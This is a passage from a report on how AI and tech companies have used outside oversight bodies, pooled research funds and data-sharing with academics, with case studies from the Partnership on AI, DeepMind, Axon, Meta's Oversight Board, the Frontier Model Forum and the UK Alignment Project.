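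Both sets of guidance led to some follow-up. Eighteen supporters of the synthetic media framework submitted case studies, with Google's among the last. The Partnership also reported on how developers of foundation models were documenting their models' effects after release, and the US standards agency cited that report. The case studies made some information about companies' practices public. But a company that writes its own case study can choose a flattering example, and describing a practice doesn't show that the guidance caused it.

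### A change at DeepMind

The best evidence that a member changed what it did concerns data enrichment workers, the people who label training data and rate models' answers. The Partnership had published recommendations on how companies should treat them, and DeepMind adopted these across the whole organisation, according to the Partnership on AI's *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind*. The resulting guidelines, listed in the Partnership on AI's *Feedback on PAI’s Guidelines and Resources*, require a team to:

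- pay every worker more than the local living wage
- run a pilot before the full project
- choose workers who suit the task
- give them verified instructions or training
- set up clear and regular ways to communicate with them.

Before this, the Partnership on AI writes, DeepMind's research teams designed such projects individually and looked for advice in various places. Afterwards they had central guidance and had to submit an application explaining their plans. The Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* explains that DeepMind, which already reviewed research involving data from people, added a step to separate studies of research participants from projects that employ data workers. DeepMind also decided to use suppliers only in regions where workers would receive cash instead of gift cards or vouchers.

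The link between recommendation and change is unusually clear here, but DeepMind was easy to persuade. Some of its researchers were already looking for ways to share good practice across the company, according to the Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps*. Others worried about the cost and extra time, but DeepMind went ahead. The guidelines affected how it treated workers but not which models it built or when it released them. The evidence also comes from the two organisations that did the work, the Partnership and DeepMind (2022), and a better review procedure doesn't prove that workers were paid better.

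The DeepMind case shows that the Partnership can improve the conduct of a company that wants to improve and needs to know how, but it doesn't show that the Partnership can change the behaviour of an unwilling one. The equally divided board had no obvious role, since a nonprofit with no company directors could have published the same recommendations. But DeepMind may have been more willing to work with an organisation it had helped to found, which would be an argument for including companies.

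### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership about three years after its launch. In its announcement, the group wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards to back them up. It hoped to help create ways of holding companies to account.

Access Now resigned in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had less and less of a role in the Partnership, and said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also described a disagreement about aims. Access Now wanted companies to assess their systems' effects on human rights and governments to ban facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, but members' views differed too much for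 the Partnership's publications to match those positions. Some governments were becoming willing to impose bans, and Access Now preferred to spend its time working with them.

Better management might have fixed the lack of consultation, but the disagreement over bans was more fundamental. An organisation that seeks consensus between companies and their critics will rarely recommend banning something that one of the companies sells. An equally divided board doesn't help and, if anything, guarantees that neither side can get a strong position adopted over the other's objections.

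This is one member's judgment, and Access Now had firmer demands than many other members. The ACLU has also campaigned against facial recognition, yet it stayed and had a director on the board in 2024. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which both joined in 2017, were no longer on the list of partners by the end of 2025. Access Now had been a member for a year, so its statement that it saw no change in the companies deserves some weight.

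Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that it was working closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour and hoped to see results over the following year. Lyons thought that reaching consensus among such different groups was hard and could not be rushed. The DeepMind changes became public in November 2022, about two years later. They support Lyons's claim that the process can work, but are a modest result for six years of meetings.

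A forum that only brings people together may still be useful. Companies would probably not have joined a body that could overrule them, and the nonprofits would then have lost a regular chance to question the companies' staff. Even Access Now wrote that it had learned from the conversations. A forum can also develop recommendations before any company is ready to use them, as roughly happened with the recommendations on data workers.

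The drawback is that a company can borrow credibility from human rights groups, as Benkler described, by pointing to their shared membership whether or not it takes their advice. The groups can object from inside, where few people will hear them, or leave and explain why. Leaving publicly attracts attention, but each group can do it only once and then loses its access.

### The tenth year

In 2026, the Partnership's tenth year, the chair passed from Apple to Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC. The new vice-chairs are Prem Natarajan, chief scientist at the bank Capital One, and Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab. The Partnership on AI's announcement shows that nobody from a founding company chairs the board for the first time. Google DeepMind kept a seat through Helen King, its vice-president of responsibility. King joined the board in 2025 with Christina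 Colclough, an advocate for workers' interests in technology.

The share of funding from nonprofits may be growing too. In May the Partnership received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years (Partnership on AI, 2026). The grant equals about 6% of what the Partnership spent in 2024. It makes the organisation a little less dependent on companies, although foundations have their own interests. The Ford Foundation, for example, helped found Humanity AI and had a director on the Partnership's board in 2024.

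The Partnership on AI gained 13 partners in 2025 and now has well over 100, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It also set up a standing council of outside researchers to advise on the rigour and independence of its work. Its current projects include the early assessment of AI agents and the effects of AI on workers.

Amazon, Apple, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are still partners. Anthropic and xAI are not listed as partners, though Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a later body run by companies alone. The Partnership's filing for 2018 no longer listed Amodei as a director. In 2026 he promised embedded evaluators inside access that the Partnership never had the power to demand.

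## Outside boards at Google, DeepMind, Axon and Meta

The Partnership on AI's outside directors had half the votes on its strategy but no say over any member's products. Google, DeepMind and Axon each set up a board to examine their own work, but these boards could only advise. Axon makes police equipment and is not a frontier AI company, but it is a useful contrast because it took its board's advice on an important product. Meta went further and promised to obey its Oversight Board, though only on individual decisions such as whether a post should stay up.

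### Google's advisory council

Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), Google hoped the council would help it handle AI's ethical risks and avoid scandals, lawsuits and staff protests. Google had adopted AI principles the year before, and the council was meant to add an outside view to its internal reviews.

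Google asked eight people to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Adams (2019) writes in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* that they would have met four times that year to make recommendations.

Before the board's first meeting, thousands of Google employees signed an open letter demanding the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) notes that the choice of a drone company executive also revived worries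 about military uses of AI.

Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In an update to the post that had introduced the council, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google wrote that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The council never met, so there is no evidence of whether Google would have followed its advice. Employees were able to influence Google more quickly than the council was likely to. They had asked only for James to be removed, but Google dissolved the whole council. Because Google had picked the members itself, it had to defend each choice. A separate appointments body might have made a politically mixed council easier to defend, though probably not to these employees.

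### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind had given outsiders much better terms in February 2016, when it launched a health unit and announced a panel of independent reviewers. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had nine members, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament.

DeepMind chose the reviewers. According to DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), they could ask any question, explore any area and reach their own conclusions. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the panel for having unfettered access, its own budget and no non-disclosure agreements. *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) says that DeepMind had looked for people "who could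 be angry and critical".

The panel published reports in July 2017 and June 2018, and DeepMind replied publicly to both. The second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) linked to DeepMind's agreements with four hospital groups and to a review by outside specialists of how people used its Streams app, so readers could check some of the evidence themselves.

Streams alerts doctors to patients who may need urgent care. In 2017 the UK's privacy regulator found that one of the hospitals using it had illegally transferred patient records to DeepMind, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). The panel could criticise DeepMind's handling of data, but only the regulator could rule on whether the hospital had broken the law. DeepMind also began working with its first hospital, the Royal Free in London, seven months before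 it announced the panel, so the panel may have been set up too late to prevent the transfer.

The panel did influence what DeepMind discussed in public. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, acknowledged that the first report had raised important questions about data governance and how DeepMind dealt with the people its work affected. In its second report, the panel asked DeepMind to explain how its health unit would make money. This mattered to patients because DeepMind belonged to Google, whose main business was advertising.

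Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind and Google announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health, according to a later note by Royal Free London. The panel ended with the move. Its right to see everything had applied to DeepMind's health unit and did not extend to Google's work on Streams. The reviewers had no vote on the transfer, although it bore directly on their question about the business. Their good access and freedom to publish did not protect them from a reorganisation by the parent company.

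### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders were also trying to limit Google's control over the rest of the company, and had some success before Google bought it in 2014 for about $600 million. 9to5Google, drawing on an article in the magazine 1843, reports that the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might create, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.

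This board had more formal power than any other in this section, but it is hard to call it third-party oversight. DeepMind refused to name the members, and all three founders were rumoured to be among them. The board's control also depended on someone recognising that a system was AGI, and experts disagree about what qualifies. There is no public evidence that the board ever blocked anything.

The founders then asked for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that a for-profit parent company would not control very powerful AI. Google turned them down after years of talks, as Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* reports.

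The founders' weak bargaining position probably explains much of this. Google already owned DeepMind and supplied its money and computing power. After an initial period with no income, DeepMind had also built speech technology and Android features for Google. Granting independence would have meant giving up control of something Google had paid for and increasingly used. The founders could no longer refuse to sell, and although they could threaten to resign, they couldn't take the company with them.

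In April 2023 Google tightened its control of DeepMind by merging it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to respond faster to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In August 2026 several engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). They worried that losing Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had led DeepMind, would end what separation remained between DeepMind and Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

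### Axon takes advice, then ignores it

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out. The decision affected a central product, and police forces might well have paid for the feature. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine departing members still credited Axon with having listened "for a time".

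Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned over the company's plan to build drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced the plan in early June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde. It intended to station the drones in schools and other likely targets, and to surround those places with cameras that streamed live video. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back before the announcement, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). In the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), the members who resigned accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them.

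Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the idea of Taser drones could save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety. Barry Friedman, one of the members who resigned, answered in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that the drones were a couple of years away even on Axon's own schedule, so there was time to consult the board first. Smith regretted that members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

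Nine of the 13 board members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused development of the drone, as Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports. The members' protest probably contributed to the pause, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the wider public criticism. But Axon later bought a company that makes drones for the military, according to Reilly's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

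The board had no formal power in either year. In 2019 Axon apparently wanted the board's answer before committing itself, and the board gave one. By 2022 Smith had already made up his mind, so members could influence the decision only by resigning publicly. The resignations may have helped to stop that project, but they also removed most of the people who could have objected to the next one.

### Meta's Oversight Board

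Meta, then called Facebook, announced in 2018 that it would create an independent board to review its decisions about what people could post. At the time, the company faced widespread anger over the misuse of users' personal data and over hate speech on its platform in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members come from around the world and serve fixed terms.

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board selects a few and judges Meta's decisions against the company's rules, its stated values and international human rights standards. It can order Meta to restore a post, remove it or put a warning screen over it. Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law, according to the board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The board can also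 recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but can reject the recommendations.

The Oversight Board's report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, acknowledges that Meta has kept its promise to obey the board's rulings. However, the rulings directly affect very few people. In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Paolo Carozza, one of its co-chairs, told Platformer in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that individual rulings mattered much in themselves. Meta can rewrite a policy after losing a case, so a ruling doesn't bind it the way a court's precedent would.

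The board also has no vote on which AI models Meta trains or releases, although it has begun to study how language models treat political speech. Even on content, it depends on Meta to answer its questions, and it complains that Meta always gives it less access than it wants.

Meta funds the board through a trust to keep Meta from punishing it for unwelcome rulings. The company put in $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. Meta can't take back what it has contributed, and the trust can spend the money only on running the board. This protects the board much more than an annual grant would, but Meta still decides whether to contribute again when the money runs low.

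### How many recommendations has Meta adopted?

The board often cites the share of its recommendations that Meta has adopted. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts it at 74% of 317 recommendations. That figure includes work in progress and things that Meta says it was already doing. The report's breakdown is more informative:

| Status on 18 August 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta fully carried it out | 60 |
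| Published information shows that Meta partly carried it out | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing practice, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

Of the 317, 60 (19%) were complete with published proof. Including the partly completed ones, the share is 34%. The rows add up to 315, not 317, and the first four make up 77% of that total, so the published 74% must come from a slightly different count.

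In December 2025, the Oversight Board's five-year report stated that Meta had "implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. That wording makes the result sound much better than the breakdown from four months earlier, unless Meta did a great deal more work in between.

Meta's separate count shows that it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). An appendix by Meta gives the status of 89 of them, presumably those still open during the second half of 2025. It lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term work and two as needing no further updates. Progress was slowest on policy, where Meta had completed 6 of 43 recommendations.

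The two counts therefore come from the company under review and a board it funds, both of which benefit from a high number. But the board has its own data team, which asks Meta for proof and publishes separate ratings, so its breakdown is more credible than its headline figure. Meta bases its assessments of the effects mainly on internal data, according to its *Tracking the Oversight Board’s Impact* (2025), though the board checks some of them with tools that Meta provides.

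### Why adoption says little about effect

Counting recommendations treats a clearer explanation on a notice and a change to the hate speech rules as equal, so a company can reach a high percentage by accepting the easy ones. The rate may also rise because the board has learned what Meta will agree to and makes easier requests. Meta might have made some of the changes anyway.

A recommendation's adoption also doesn't show whether it helped anyone. Meta started labelling AI-made content in 2024 after the board recommended it. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items and Instagram users 330 million. They clicked for more information on about 2% of the items on Facebook and 4% on Instagram. A label can inform people who never click on it, but these numbers don't measure whether the labels led to fewer people being deceived.

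Some recommendations have better evidence behind them. Meta used to remove many posts that used "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", to refer to people it had designated as dangerous. No other single word led to more removals. After Meta relaxed the rule, the board's data team found that the daily number of posts with the word and over 50,000 views was 19.5% higher. The team compared the months before and after the change, so events in the Middle East could account for part of the increase.

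Another change let users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious offence by completing a short lesson. In three months of early 2025, nearly 3 million people started the lesson and more than 80% finished it. The change therefore benefited more than 2 million people, far more than the board could reach by ruling on individual posts.

Meta's cross-check programme gave prominent users extra reviews before their posts came down. After a whistleblower revealed it, the board questioned Meta, published an account of how the programme worked and made 32 recommendations. Meta admitted "a lack of governance" and later reported that it had cut the time to resolve most cases by 96%. The board's right to ask questions made the problem easier to understand and fix. This supports the argument that outsiders can narrow the information gap, although the board needed a leak to know what to ask about.

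### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would moderate content much less strictly. Meta replaced its US fact-checking partners with Community Notes, comments that users write and rate. It also lifted bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on describing women as property, and stopped scanning for less serious violations. Zuckerberg argued that the old system had led to too much censorship, but Meta gave no examples or error rates, as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports.

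The board could not block these rule changes because its binding power covers only decisions on individual content. Meta decides whether to consult the board about a policy in advance. In April the board criticised the overhaul and made 17 recommendations, which Meta could accept or reject like any others.

The adoption figures barely reflect this episode. The number of recommendations with full published proof of adoption rose by 15 between the board's annual reports for 2023 and 2024, even though the later count came seven months after the overhaul. Meta could carry out old recommendations while making much larger changes that the board had never proposed.

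Meta later asked for the board's opinion on expanding Community Notes to other countries. In March 2026 the board answered that the notes were not a proper substitute for fact-checking and could endanger human rights if Meta introduced them worldwide. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) reports that users had produced only 900 published notes in the programme's first six months in the United States. Professional fact-checkers labelled about 35 million posts in the European Union over the same period. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one fact-check can lead to labels on many copies of a claim, but the gap is still very large.

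FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026) reports that by September Meta was preparing to test the notes in 16 Latin American countries, and that the board warned again about abandoning independent fact-checks. The board's advice may have had some effect, since a test is more cautious than a full launch, but it did not stop the expansion.

### The board in 2026

The board's role expanded in 2026, when it began a trial in which it could review Meta's decisions to disable accounts, which had long frustrated users. In June it raised serious questions about whether Meta treated the owners of banned accounts fairly, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

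On 20 October, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of elections, covering Brazil and the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. In *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, Combs (2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics suspected suppression. The statement was quicker than a formal case but was not binding.

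In April, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had significantly cut the board's funding that year, planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might then end it altogether. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Sources linked the cuts to the cost of Meta's AI data centres and to its shift towards automated moderation. The board's criticism may also have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

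Meta then added money to keep the board running through 2028. The sum was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the company would also keep referring difficult cases to the board and answering its recommendations.

The size of this cut is unclear because accounts of Meta's previous pledge, made in 2024, differ. The board's annual report describes a contribution of $30 million to cover its work through 2027, while Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports at least $30 million a year for three years. If Quartz is right, the new money is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year. Quartz also reports that Meta had transferred only part of the funds for 2028 while the two sides discussed the board's future.

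As designed, the trust prevents Meta from reclaiming its earlier contributions. But the board still needs new money from Meta every few years, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company. One option under discussion is for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. Those companies would have to pay for it and promise to obey its rulings, and no other platform agreed to anything similar in the board's first five years.

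## Pooled money and shared research

Meta's trust keeps the company from taking back money it has given the Oversight Board. Companies have also tried to support outside researchers without directing them, either by pooling money with other donors or by sharing data with academics. The independence of such research depends on who chooses the questions, who holds the data and who controls publication. For instance, a company can give up control of publication and still decide which data the researchers see.

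### A forum without outsiders

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 as an industry body for the safe development of frontier AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is funded by members' fees and does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*.

The Partnership on AI gives outsiders half the seats on its board, but the Frontier Model Forum gives them none. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each member company. Judging by their job titles, at least four work on policy or public affairs. The Forum's revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

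The founders had planned to let outsiders advise the Forum, and in their announcement, published by Anthropic (2023), they promised an advisory board to help guide its strategy. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* added that this board would represent a range of perspectives. The annual report published two years later lists only the company directors.

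The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks and to disclose how they manage those risks. Applicants must also provide evidence that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release and that they support outside evaluations. The published criteria set no penalty for a member that later stops meeting them.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell each other about three kinds of problem:

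- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

This could let one company fix a flaw that a rival found first. It does less for outsiders because only the member companies signed, although the Forum's mandate also covers sharing information with governments and civil society. Outsiders have a small part in a newer project, a method for rating how dangerous it is when someone gets around a model's protections against cyberattacks. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, they can comment on the method until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will then review the comments in consultation with its members.

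Three members may soon go further and set up a standards body without outside oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies want to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight of the body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They are modelling it on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The SEC supervises FINRA, but the planned body would lack this important safeguard.

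### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's main support for outside research is the AI Safety Fund, which it launched in October 2023. The four founding companies, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropic organisations (Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations) contributed. The Forum first described the fund as worth more than $10 million and now puts it at $12 million. It does not break down the total by donor, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from the companies.

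A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, but its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said that it would draw on the companies' expertise. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum's directors all work for AI companies, and it now manages money for independent research on those companies' products.

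The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first gave $4 million to 12 recipients, for work such as testing models for biological dangers and detecting deceptive behaviour. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, whom the Forum chose from over 100 proposals. That leaves at most $2.8 million of the $12 million, before any running costs or other grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the rest will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems, which suggests the Forum will have more say over the research questions than in an open competition.

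Some of the grants paid for research into the dangers of the donors' own models. SecureBio used one to build a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, which shows whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work. Companies, regulators and academics can all use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the Forum issued its annual report, Nemesys was still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. However, both projects examine what models can do, which a company may find easier to accept than research into how its executives make decisions.

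### Company money in a government fund

The Alignment Project puts a government body between the companies and the researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, launched it in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend. It started with £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new total at £27 million, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI.

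More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied in the first round. The institute shortlisted 101 and made 60 grants, generally worth £50,000 to £1 million each. It had set the research priorities in advance, and its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel then assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. This separation makes it harder for staff to favour projects they helped shape.

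The companies can still influence the research in some ways. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says each funder may score applications by its own criteria. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says any limits on publication depend on the type of project and the funder. Standard grant rules usually apply, and the document mentions extra restrictions mainly for start-ups that take venture capital. A blanket right to publish would have protected researchers better, and requiring company contributions to go to general support, as the Partnership on AI does, would have kept a donor from choosing projects.

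People in a small field also tend to have several roles. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the project's advisory board, which includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the grants. The institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that any adviser improperly influenced a decision.

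The government promised a second round for summer 2026. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute, now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Funding the institute does not oblige a company to let it examine anything. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a new model for the second time in a month. Both companies were funding alignment research through the institute.

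A month later, both companies backed a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect and respond to biological threats. The government will put in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million between them. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will contribute no cash, only computing, credits for using their models, access and technical support. Researchers need this support, and few could afford it at market prices. But credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and a laboratory that relies on them will find it harder to change suppliers or risk offending its current ones.

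### Social Science One

Alignment researchers can do a good deal of work with public models, but research on social media depends much more on data that only the platforms have. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, the political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One to give academics access to Facebook's data without giving Facebook control of their findings.

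King and Persily explained the design in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*. A company will not show outsiders its secrets if they can publish whatever they see, but academics who need permission to publish are not independent. The design therefore divided the work between two groups. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see what data the company had and choose the topics, but give up the right to publish from what it saw. Other academics would then apply to use particular datasets and could publish without the company's approval. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, and the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, would organise the review of proposals.

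This gave Facebook no formal say over the questions, the money or the publications, but Facebook still held the data. King and Persily had expected the first large release to take about two months, but it took 20. Facebook worried about users' privacy and its legal duties, which was understandable so soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In the summer of 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw if Facebook did not deliver the data, and that December the project's European advisers publicly called the situation untenable.

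Facebook finally released the dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million web links shared on the platform, with counts of how many users had seen, clicked or shared each one. To protect privacy, Facebook added random errors to the counts. The errors matter little for a link that millions of people saw, but they can hide the pattern for a link that few people in a particular age group saw. The dataset was therefore much better for studying popular news than small groups.

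A worse problem emerged in September 2021, when Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the data did not match figures in a report Facebook had published. The company then admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not infer from their activity. Researchers had spent many months on the data, and some had to redo their work. Facebook apologised and called it a technical error, and there is no evidence that it left the users out deliberately. Academics could not check the dataset against the original records, so they found the mistake only because Facebook had published other figures.

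### The 2020 election study

For its next large project, Facebook (soon to be renamed Meta) worked with academics directly. King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who put together a team of 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Terms agreed in advance let them publish whatever they found, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*.

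The academics helped choose the questions and design the experiments. They registered their analysis plans before they had the data, which makes it harder to search the results for a convenient finding. Their papers state that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block a result. Meta did not pay them, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

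Meta's employees ran the analyses on the raw user data, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook* from CITAP, a research centre whose own Deen Freelon was one of the academics on the team. The academics could decide what to calculate and examine the results, but they relied on Meta to do the calculations and to tell them how its systems operated. The Annenberg School is therefore too generous when it describes their access as having no strings attached.

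The project was due to publish in the summer of 2021, but the first four of 16 planned papers came out in July 2023, after another US presidential campaign had begun. The journalist Mathew Ingram reports several causes for the delay, including data that took longer to analyse than expected and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which extended the project.

The experiments changed what consenting users saw and then measured their opinions. One showed posts in chronological order instead of ranking them with Meta's algorithm, and another removed reshared posts. These changes affected what people saw and did on the platforms but did not measurably alter their political attitudes, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Removing reshared posts also made people less informed about political news. A later paper, *The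 Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on users' turnout, polarisation or political knowledge.

Although the academics controlled the papers, Meta could still publicise its own interpretation of these results. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote that the results added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Academics on the project disagreed with this reading, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. The experiments lasted weeks or months, so they could not show what years of social media had done to people or to politics as a whole.

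### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison followed the project throughout as its independent observer. In *Independence by Permission*, published in Science with the first papers, Wagner (2023) judged the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy. He found flaws in the process but thought Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*.

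Yet Wagner did not want other companies and academics to copy the project. He wrote that the research was independent, "but it was independence by permission from Meta", in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta had decided whether the project would happen and who could access the data. Wagner also warned that outsiders cannot ask about parts of a company's systems that they do not know exist, and that the company has little reason to tell them.

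A dispute the following year made this worry more concrete. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) had reported that the time-ordered feed, tested in a three-month experiment from late September 2020, showed people more content from untrustworthy sources than Meta's algorithm did. The algorithm therefore seemed to be protecting users from misinformation.

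But Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation and unrest. In a letter to Science, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) calculated that untrustworthy news's share of all news views fell by at least 24% after the changes. The experiment's comparison group saw feeds produced by this changed algorithm, so the experiment may have made Meta's algorithm look better than it normally was.

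Guess and colleagues stood by their findings, replying that their paper had already warned that the results might be different at another time or with another version of the algorithm. This is a fair defence of the measurements, and Meta had publicly announced some of its emergency measures. The changes also matter less for the finding that political attitudes stayed the same. But readers could not learn from a general warning that the algorithm changed halfway through the experiment, or by how much. The academics' right to publish could not help them here, because Meta ran the platform and could alter the comparison group's feed at any time.

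### Does funding change findings?

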